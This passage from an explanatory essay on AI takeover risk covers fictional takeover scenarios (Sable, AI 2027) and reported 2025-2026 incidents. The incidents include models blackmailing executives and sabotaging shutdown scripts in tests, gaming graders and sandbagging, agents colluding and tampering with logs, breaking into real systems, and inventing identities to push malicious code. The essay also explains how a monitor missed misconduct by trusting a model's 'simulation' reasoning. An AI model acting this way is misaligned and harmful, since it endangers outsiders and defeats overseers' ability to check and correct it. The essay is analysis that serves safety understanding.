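But the scenario also requires people to keep making the same mistake for over two years. One vote is enough to change the result. In the other ending, the committee slows down, OpenBrain builds an AI it can monitor, and a small group of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. The scenario also assumes that OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American competitors. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) acknowledges that several companies were close together at the start of 2026, and explores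 a version in which two are only a month behind.

### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Soares tell a more dramatic story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the story begins when a company called Galvanic runs its new model, Sable, on 200,000 chips for 16 hours to see whether it can solve hard mathematical problems, including the unproved Riemann hypothesis.

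Sable reasons in strings of numbers instead of words. According to a passage from the book in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a person would need fourteen thousand years to think as many thoughts as Sable has in one night. During the run, its way of thinking changes so much that Galvanic's alarms no longer recognise dangerous ideas, and it concludes that it could achieve more if it escaped. For this to happen, the alarms must fail unnoticed, and Galvanic must have tested them only on earlier models that thought differently.

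Sable knows that Galvanic will use the night's work to train it further. It repeats certain thoughts while solving problems so that training will strengthen them in all its future copies. It also decides not to prove the Riemann hypothesis, because that would attract attention. The plan works only if Sable succeeds on its first try and the engineers accept good results that they don't understand.

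Galvanic releases Sable to corporate customers, and the customers' copies begin to cooperate. The copies steal the model's weights, obtain 2,000 chips through theft or fraud, and set up another copy that nobody monitors. Over the next few months Sable takes remote jobs, runs scams, befriends lonely people and sabotages rival AI developers. This works only if no bank, data centre, police force or intelligence agency connects the incidents. At this stage Sable can't make itself much smarter, because it doesn't know how to do so without changing its own goals.

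Sable can't kill everyone to stop them from building a competing AI, because it needs people to keep the data centres running. Instead, it secretly arranges the release of a virus that seems like a mild cold and later causes cancer. Only AI can design treatments for each patient quickly enough, so governments devote all the world's chips to running a version of Sable. A tenth of humanity dies within six months, and robots take over the jobs of the dead. For the plan to succeed, the virus has to work as intended the first time, and people have to blame a human researcher and trust the AI with the cure.

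Three years after its first night, Sable understands its own workings well enough to improve itself safely, and it quickly becomes superintelligent. It invents technology that makes human workers unnecessary. Then it either kills the survivors or boils the oceans with the waste heat from its industry.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objects that the new method of running Sable on many chips at once seems designed to make a single AI dangerous overnight. He also thinks the hacking and the plague are unnecessary, because investors will compete to build automated factories for AI without being tricked. AI in Context made a video of the story and found it could leave out some of the book's more speculative technology. In the video, Sable reasons in text and runs as many separate copies, like a more capable version of today's models.

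Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* that they chose a slow and comprehensible version. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, and the story could then have gone straight to superintelligence. That version would remove many of people's chances to catch Sable, but it would rely even more on the rapid self-improvement discussed in the previous section.

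The AIs in the two stories would have to be stopped in different ways. Sable has to commit crimes on several continents without anyone noticing a pattern, so good policing and computer security might stop it. Agent-5 breaks few rules, and the people who could stop it see most of what it does, but they would have to refuse help that seems to be working.

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

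Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route that needs no secret plan. They argue that people influence the systems they live under both through explicit control, such as voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems can't work without them. For example, an employer who treats workers badly may lose the best ones, regardless of the law. Replacing people with AI first removes the influence they have from being needed, and then weakens their explicit control, as in the earlier example of falling wages and consumer spending.

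A state needs people to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its army. Governments funded by oil are often less responsive to their citizens because they don't need their taxes, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies could become less responsive too. Even dictators need soldiers who will obey them, and some have fallen because troops refused to fire on a crowd. Automated police wouldn't refuse unless someone had designed them to. Elections could continue, but a government would have less to fear from ignoring the result.

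Culture depends on people to spread it, so a song, custom or belief that quickly ruins everyone who adopts it tends not to last. If AI systems came to write most texts, choose who sees them and read many of them, ideas could spread because they worked well for AI systems, even if they did people no good. People might also come to prefer AI companions to one another, which would make it harder for them to organise against these changes.

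Competition drives all this. A company that keeps expensive human managers may lose its customers to one that doesn't, and a country that restricts AI may fall behind its neighbours. People will lose influence in this way if AI keeps improving until it is better and cheaper than they are, and if they fail to agree on limits while they still have something to bargain with.

*Why do we need social singularity?* argues that such accounts leave out conflict. Their feedback loops only make matters worse, whereas real societies push back. People also react to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. Likewise, workers who expect AI to take their jobs might strike or vote for restrictions years before it could do so.

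That is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth, but resistance has to come early to work. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers, so it would achieve little once most of the work no longer required people. Early resistance might also cause social upheaval that makes rushed or reckless use of AI more likely.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, question the step from intelligence to power. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish a system's capability from its power, which is its ability to change its environment. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors did before farming, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. They argue that greater capability doesn't automatically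 bring power, and that people can prevent it from doing so by giving an AI only the access it needs for its task, monitoring it, and building in mechanisms that stop it when something goes wrong. OpenBrain did not limit access in this way when it let Agent-4 run its security.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect AI to spread slowly, because new methods have to become useful products, and people and organisations then have to change how they work. Electric power made little difference to measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers couldn't safely let them learn by trial and error. One widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well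 in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. A survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of working hours.

Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI's effect on real software engineering to be modest, but that no longer fits the speed-up at Anthropic described in the previous section. Their general point about hospitals, courts and factories may still hold. But AI could spread slowly through the economy as a whole and still gain power quickly in a few important places. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain and many of the most powerful people in Washington rely on Agent-5 months before its public release. An arms race could also push a government to skip its usual checks.

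Sable steals what it needs instead of waiting for adoption. But it depends on robot factories and automated laboratories that someone must already have built. Slow adoption would leave both AI systems with less to seize.

The comparison with early humans can also support the other side. People took thousands of years to accumulate the knowledge and tools that now make them powerful. An AI wouldn't have to start from nothing, since it could learn from the same books and use the same machines. It would at first lack permission to use them, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor put so much weight on access.

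They also predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. If they are right, that would rule out an AI that can talk its way past any guard. It wouldn't rule out Agent-5, which gives people advice that serves their short-term interests, such as winning an election or staying ahead of China.

### From power to extinction

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* that nobody had shown how this would happen. He argues that even if machines were superintelligent, wanted to take over and couldn't be unplugged, someone would still have to explain how they would kill every last person. Marcus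 says he has never seen anyone who predicts extinction do this "with nuance and sophistication". He considers the story of Sable the best attempt so far but finds it weak, and says that writers who predict extinction know nothing about how war works.

Marcus is right that killing everyone is much harder than gaining power. People live on remote islands, in submarines and in places with no internet connection. An AI that killed everyone would also lose the people who maintain its hardware. Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* explains that, for AI to be self-sufficient, machines would have to run power stations, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. The article treats self-sufficiency as a requirement for complete extinction and a milestone AI would reach fairly late.

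Both scenarios take account of this problem. Sable's virus leaves enough people alive to run the data centres, and Consensus-1 waits for its robots. But neither scenario shows that the machines could be ready in time. *AI 2027* has factories producing a million robots a month at the end of 2028. If output then doubled every year, they would make about 30 million more by mid-2030, roughly two and a half times the American manufacturing workforce. That might be enough to run the AI's own power stations and chip factories if the robots were as versatile as people and worked day and night. The scenario assumes even faster growth, and it depends on robots that can do every essential job, including those nobody has yet thought to automate.

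Marcus's objection therefore makes extinction by 2030 look less likely, but it applies less to extinction in later decades, and hardly at all to a takeover that leaves people alive. The slow route that Kulveit and colleagues describe doesn't require a war.

### Would rivals reach a balance?

Another objection comes from biology and game theory. Powerful creatures with clashing goals usually don't fight to the death, because they would lose too much. Some help each other. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves walk among their young, probably because the wolves keep other predators away, and the wolves leave the young alone because the monkeys help them find rodents. People could wipe out bees but protect them because they pollinate plants. Others avoid or ignore each other, as people mostly do with jellyfish and plankton. An AI that wanted more energy might find it easier to build its own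 solar farms than to fight people for their power stations. Greater intelligence would make it better at destroying people but also better at cooperating with them or staying out of their way, so it isn't obvious why destruction should become more likely.

The objection is a useful reminder that different goals need not lead to war, but each of these balances lasts only while its causes do. If a cheap machine could pollinate crops, self-interest would no longer give people a reason to protect bees. Indifference is also safe only for creatures that don't live where someone else wants to build. People have nothing against most rainforest animals, but have wiped out many by clearing their forests. The number of species that people ignore is reassuring only if humans would be more like plankton than like those animals, but humans use a lot of land, energy and metal that a superintelligence might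 want.

Several AI systems might also keep one another in check, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that this would help. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, they say it hardly matters to people whether one AI or a group carries out a plan to gain power at humanity's expense. Two companies can settle a dispute without giving anything to the ants on the disputed land, and the two AI systems in *AI 2027* do much the same. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for a group in which one AI already cares about people. If even one of several equally powerful systems were well aligned, the others might have to include human interests in any deal they made with it.

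### Can the result be predictable when the route isn't?

Yudkowsky and Soares don't defend the details of their story. In the book, they compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against Stockfish, a chess program that plays far better than any human. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will win, even though nobody can predict its moves. Similarly, they write in *Why did you pick this setup?* that if almost every path leads to the same outcome, one can predict that outcome without knowing the path. They invite unconvinced readers to write their own detailed stories, and say that the optimistic ones usually rely on an AI that is unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically weak.

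This is a sound form of argument, and it explains why finding a flaw in one story doesn't settle much. Suppose a story has eight steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the earlier ones do. The whole story has only about a 6% chance of coming true. But if there were 20 such stories, all independent of each other, the chance that at least one would come true is about 70%.

But the stories aren't independent. They all require an AI whose goals conflict with people's, enough computing power to run it, and machines or people to do its physical work. If any of these is missing, all 20 stories fail. In the extreme case where they all succeed or fail together, the total stays at 6% however many stories there are. The number of possible routes matters much less than how likely their shared requirements are.

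Chess also leaves out one of these requirements, because Stockfish starts every game with the same pieces as its opponent. With only a king and two pawns against a full set, it would lose to any competent player because it would have no winning moves to find. A new AI system starts with far fewer resources than humanity, so the comparison works only if the system can get more before a conflict begins. Both detailed scenarios are largely about how it might do that.

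The same reasoning applies to defences. In *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that closing one route would only make a superintelligence choose another. If laboratories everywhere refused to make dangerous DNA, the superintelligence could start a cult or use robots to build its own laboratory. They add that any channel through which it could do good would also let it do harm. But channels differ in how much harm they allow and how quickly. A system that can only answer chemists' questions has a harder task than one that runs their laboratory, and every extra step gives people another chance to notice. Limiting the computing power an AI can reach would also do more than blocking a single weapon, because it affects every route. Yudkowsky and Soares want to remove the most obvious requirement of every route, the superintelligence itself,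 and say that the realistic time to stop a rogue one is before anyone creates it.

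## What has the behaviour of real AI systems shown?

AI systems have blackmailed fictional executives in tests, sabotaged a shutdown script and broken into the computers of real organisations. In nearly every documented case, they did so while trying to finish a task they had been given. Investigators have found little sign of any system following a longer plan of its own, but they have found systems taking credentials, accounts and access that nobody had offered them, sometimes for days before anyone noticed.

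### Blackmail and shutdown tests

The blackmail described earlier comes from Anthropic's "agentic misalignment" tests of 2025. Researchers put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email and gave them harmless business goals. In the best-known version, the model read that the company would soon replace it with a system that had a different goal, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. In 100 runs each, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose him 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%. In a deliberately extreme version, an accident trapped the executive in a server room, and many of the models cancelled the alert that would have brought help.

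The researchers then tested the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals separately. Models still blackmailed the executive when their replacement would have shared their goal, and some leaked company secrets when the company only changed direction. With neither pressure, the misconduct almost disappeared. Instrumental convergence predicts this pattern, but the scenario also encouraged it, because the researchers had closed off the milder options and put the compromising emails close to the deadline. The 96% figure comes from a model's behaviour in one contrived inbox, so it doesn't show how often models would behave this way in an office. Anthropic said it knew of no case in real use.

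Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, tested shutdown more directly in the same year. It asked models to solve simple maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut down the computer. The models could edit the shutdown script. When the instructions told the model to allow the shutdown, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 runs out of 100. Without that instruction, it did so in 79.

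Critics objected that the model had two conflicting orders: to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from finishing. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test with wording that gave the shutdown priority, and the resistance vanished. Palisade's later, much larger study still found sabotage despite explicit instructions to allow shutdown, with one combination of model and prompt reaching 97% of runs. Sabotage was also more common when the prompt said the model would never run again.

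Since the behaviour is this sensitive to wording, a fixed drive to survive is an unlikely explanation for it. The finding is less reassuring about whether an off switch would work, because an operator in an emergency might also give an order that conflicts with an earlier one.

### Models that learn to please their grader

Developers train agents partly by having an automated grader score their work. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

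*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to tell them apart by changing what models believed about the grader. The researchers, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

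They did this with two versions of o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. Each figure comes from about 300 runs:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version kept its promises almost perfectly when it expected honesty to earn a reward, so it would have received an excellent score on an honesty test run under those conditions.

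The researchers also ran 14 coding tests on harmless style choices, such as whether to use double quotation marks. As training went on, the model sided more often with the grader against users and developers. When two other authorities disagreed, its preference between them changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, which weakens Turner's view that reward mostly shapes habits without becoming something the model pursues.

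The trend was stronger in some tests than in others. Because these were unfinished models that no customer used, the study can't show how far safety training would have reversed it. In a separate experiment, after a smaller OpenAI model had practised cheating on tests, the average shift in its behaviour towards the grader's supposed wishes rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

Finished models also cheat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that most of them wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. Højmark and colleagues also cite a case from Anthropic's records in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the answers to a task without permission. It then handed in a deliberately worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious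 if anyone checks".

If a model behaves well to get a good grade, its good behaviour depends on a competent grader being present. Such a model has no plan to take over the world, but nobody knows what it would do once it could ignore the grader or take control of the scoring.

### The intrusions of summer 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a secure test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's models did this to cheat on an evaluation, as Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*. OpenAI didn't know about the intrusion while it was happening, according to Fortune (2026).

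Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, then spent six days at OpenAI for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the findings in a post with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they found a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept the results, and some tried to tamper with logs.

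This incident looked more like a conspiracy than any other that year, though the aim was a better score. The investigation was also limited, because OpenAI chose which week the investigators would examine and they had only six days to understand the conduct of 1,200 agents.

Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, described three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, and published a long assessment of the behaviour. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a system must find hidden data on a practice network. The instructions said there was no internet access and set no limits on where the model could look, but an outside partner's misconfigured test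 environment was connected to the internet.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable | Entered an outside party's machine and read personal information | It used up its budget |
| Opus 4.7 | It couldn't find the data, then came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | It lost access |
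| Mythos 5 | It found credentials that led to the real internet | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and entered a security firm's database | The session ran out of time |
| Internal research model | Its target shut down automatically after 24 hours | Broke into an unrelated organisation's system | It recognised a real company and stopped |

In July Anthropic called these cases closer to operational failures, because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident on its own. The copies judged 79% of the evidence to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

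They also replayed the moment when Mythos 5 settled on its plan. When they added signs that the system was real, the share of runs in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It stopped using that route only when told outright that the computer it was contacting was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

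Opus 4.7, by contrast, knew that the company was real but assumed that the organisers had arranged permission. In replays, it acted against the company's system about 69% of the time. A banner denying permission reduced this to 23%, and what remained was mostly harmless reading. A note from the operator reduced it to zero.

Anthropic now describes the problem as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. In its account, the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue, and kept going when they might do harm. A search of some 481 million records found no other incident as serious. The search doesn't give a useful accident rate, because few of the runs it covered could have reached an outside system.

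*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) cites similar reports from Meta and Google. Meta published a notice in August about an outside test of its Muse Spark 1.1 model, and Google admitted in September that a model had entered three outside systems. Since four developers were affected, a fault in one company's training can't explain all the cases. But these were separate accidents with different models and tasks, so counting them can't show which developer's systems are safest.

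### The British test and its replay

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Nine of the 10 were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In this case, AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

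In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project run by someone with no connection to the test. It then invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer didn't, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reported that Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

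Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI tested whether the model would have stopped if it had understood the situation better. During long tasks, an agent periodically replaces its full history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added up to 16 clarifications, and let the model continue with a simulator in place of the internet. The clarifications stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real.

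The attack rate didn't fall with the full set of clarifications, and Mythos 5 continued in all 25 runs. So few runs could have missed a true refusal rate of about 10%, but not a much higher one. When the researchers added a section headed "do not attack", the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

They also paused the task and asked the model about its plan. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. When the task resumed, it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in this comparison often did the same, though for several of them the gap between what they said and what they did shrank or vanished when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

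Mythos 5 often defended its conduct with poor arguments. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI assistant, although many human programmers keep such a file. It sometimes treated dates in 2026 as proof of a simulation, although the year was 2026. Every bad argument the researchers identified supported the conclusion that would let the model continue.

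The position of the warning may explain why these results seem to conflict with Anthropic's finding that a flat statement could stop Mythos 5. In another of Anthropic's experiments, a reminder about the limits of the task stopped the model 90% of the time if it was the last thing the model read, but only 40% of the time if it came three steps earlier. AISI's clarifications were in a summary of past work, where the model's continuing activity could have outweighed them.

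Both sets of replays start partway through an attack, so they measure how readily a model abandons an attack more than how readily it starts one. They also rely heavily on what models write about their own reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

### Power-seeking or recklessness?

The incidents match much of what the theory of power-seeking predicts. A system given a narrow task sought money, accounts and other people's credentials because they would help with it. OpenAI's agents also worked together and interfered with the records people would use to check on them. If weak and closely watched systems do this for a test score, a stronger system with a larger goal might do much more harm.

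Anthropic thinks recklessness is the more likely explanation. In its own four cases it found no coordination between agents, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise eight times, but another configuration error prevented it. When researchers replayed the internal model's run and offered it a way to give up without penalty, it gave up every time within four steps of losing its target. A system that wanted access for its own sake would have had little reason to leave.

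AISI acknowledged that its design and setup of the evaluation were partly responsible for the agents' behaviour, Bot Mutiny reports. According to Cyber Daily, the tasks had no apparent solution, which pushed the agents towards more transgressive approaches. AISI added that it hadn't previously been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to manipulate people.

Recklessness is the better explanation of what Anthropic's models did. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the argument for takeover never required a desire for power separate from a system's other goals. The 2026 cases lacked the persistence and scale of a takeover, since the agents sought only enough access to finish one exercise and did not try to keep it afterwards. These tests can't show whether a system with an open-ended goal would stop at that point.

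The flawed conditions gave the models the opportunity but don't explain why they took it. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks, missing permissions and badly configured computers. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) makes the same point about agents that carry out long tasks without supervision.

Anthropic's finding about concealment does not extend to OpenAI's agents, which tried to alter logs. Anthropic also built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of its released models carried out the attack, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat did so in 38% of runs. This result and those of Højmark and colleagues suggest that rewarding models for cheating may be one way ordinary corner-cutting leads to more serious misbehaviour.

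Anthropic was judging its own products, and has invited METR to investigate independently. Its candour about training counts in its favour. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on impossible tasks where only accepting failure was rewarded. Staff found the other version much more usable, so Anthropic released that one, and it now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake. The episode supports the claim that people may fail to prevent misalignment, because the company had a partial remedy and dropped it on weak evidence that it made the model lazier.

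### Newer models and the problem of test awareness

Anthropic's later models have attacked less often than Mythos 5. The table lists the models in order of release and gives the share of simulated runs in which each misbehaved. The first two measures are Anthropic's, and the last comes from 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues used.

| Model | Severely harmful act in a hacking exercise | Tried to leave its restricted environment | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
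|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% | 8% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 60% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0.3% |

Mythos 5 behaved worse than the models before and after it. In the hacking exercise, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 committed a severely harmful act in 21% and 22% of runs, slightly less often than the newest models in this comparison. The improvement since Mythos 5 is therefore partly a return to earlier levels, although attempts to leave the restricted environment have fallen well below those levels.

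OpenAI's models moved in the opposite direction in AISI's scenarios. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, but GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 7% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%. GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles as its reason for not attacking, so part of the rise may be because the newer models are better at overcoming them. In the runs where Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped short of attacking, they mostly cited the limits of the task or the harm to others, which is more encouraging.

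All these figures come from simulations, and a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is in one. It may do things that it wouldn't do to real people because it thinks its surroundings are fake, in which case the test will exaggerate the danger. But it may also behave unusually well because it suspects that researchers are checking its conduct, and the test will then understate the danger.

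Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of the situations it believes are real, but never when it suspects a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, researchers will measure a misconduct rate of 2%. If its successor recognises 99% of tests and is otherwise identical, the measured rate falls to 0.2%. The new model looks ten times safer, but it still misbehaves 20% of the time in real use, where it has little reason to suspect a test.

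There is some evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of runs where it said the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it said it was being tested. In AISI's scenarios, Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better detection of tests. Bad behaviour from a model that doesn't suspect a test is stronger evidence than good behaviour from a model that does.

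The poor results, by contrast, might exaggerate the danger. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the simulator was inventing its results, so its 32% might overstate what it would do to real people. In every severely harmful run of Anthropic's hacking exercise, the model correctly treated at least part of its surroundings as fake. That isn't a full defence, because Mythos 5 gave the same reason in the summer's incidents and was wrong. OpenAI has also found models describing their surroundings as a simulation in 0.76% of its internal use, where the work was real.

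False claims of this kind can mislead the systems developers use to monitor their models. One of Anthropic's monitors, an AI model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because it accepted the claim in Mythos 5's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers hid the reasoning, leaving only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half.

### How close are present systems to escaping control?

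In February, before any of the summer's disclosures, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded that existing systems showed only early signs of the abilities needed for a loss of control. A system would have to evade oversight, carry out long plans and withstand attempts to stop it, all at the same time and outside a laboratory. The report also warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

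The report's doubts about long tasks quickly went out of date. In the summer's incidents, Anthropic's four cases involved runs of roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and OpenAI's agents kept up a joint effort for days. The report's broader judgement has held up better. The agents gained access to particular systems, but there is no sign that they could have kept it against determined opposition, and AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. By the report's criteria, present systems have come closest to evading oversight and remain furthest from resisting people who have noticed them.

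## How likely do experts think a takeover is, and why do they disagree?

Most surveyed experts think AI probably won't cause human extinction or anything comparable, but few treat the chance as negligible. The typical AI researcher puts it at about 5%. In forecasting tournaments and panels, the median estimate for this century has ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on who answered and what counted as a catastrophe. Some well-known individuals put the chance close to zero, and others close to 100%. People in the field call this kind of estimate P(doom).

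Few of these numbers measure the likelihood of takeover itself. Most of the survey questions are about extinction or mass death, which people could also cause by misusing AI. Many of the questions wouldn't cover a takeover that left everyone alive.

### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the round from autumn 2023. The survey went to researchers who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them took part, a response rate of 15%. Each respondent saw one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

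| Probability that this happens because of | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The question about control is the closest to takeover, and its median is twice that of the first question. The two medians are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The median for control is probably higher because mentioning a cause made the danger easier to picture.

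The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. On the first question, the middle half of the answers spanned 19 percentage points. Between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance. Yet 68% of those surveyed thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones. Respondents were also fairly sceptical about power-seeking, judging it the least likely of eleven traits that some advanced AI systems might have in 2043.

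These answers are now mostly of historical interest. The same respondents expected AI to need about 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. A model solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, after about three years. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024, but Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, still described its results as "coming soon" in her 2025 *FAQ* on their methods.

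Researchers may have grown more cautious since then. In a new survey reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In 2023, about 35% of the AI Impacts respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The two surveys asked different questions, so they can't show exactly how far opinion has moved.

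### Forecasting tournaments and expert panels

AI researchers know the technology, but they have no special training in prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, therefore compares specialists' forecasts with those of superforecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes superforecasters as people who have been unusually accurate in geopolitical forecasting competitions.

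From June to October 2022, the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had 169 people forecast threats to humanity and try to change one another's minds. In May and June 2026, the institute put similar questions to its newer panel, LEAP, and published the answers in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. In the table, "catastrophe" means AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and "extinction" means fewer than 5,000 people survive.

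| Median forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 superforecasters, extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| 2022 AI experts, extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| 2022 superforecasters, catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| 2022 AI experts, catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| 2026 experts, catastrophe if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| 2026 experts, catastrophe if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

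In 2022 the AI experts thought extinction by 2100 was about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. The institute paid participants for persuading others, but few people changed their minds, even among the most active, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the tournament. The institute then recruited 22 people because they disagreed about AI and had them work through their differences together. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

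The 2026 forecasts suggest that part of the disagreement is about how fast AI will progress. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. Someone who accepts both medians for 2100 and treats these scenarios as the only possibilities would put the overall risk at 3.6% if they gave rapid progress a 20% chance, and at 8.4% if they gave it an 80% chance, even if their view on whether AI would seek power stayed the same.

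Experts don't seem to have become much more pessimistic after four years of fast progress. Even for the rapid scenario, the 2026 forecasters gave a slightly lower figure for 2100 than the AI experts gave in 2022. But the two groups had different members, and the 2026 forecasters answered before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems.

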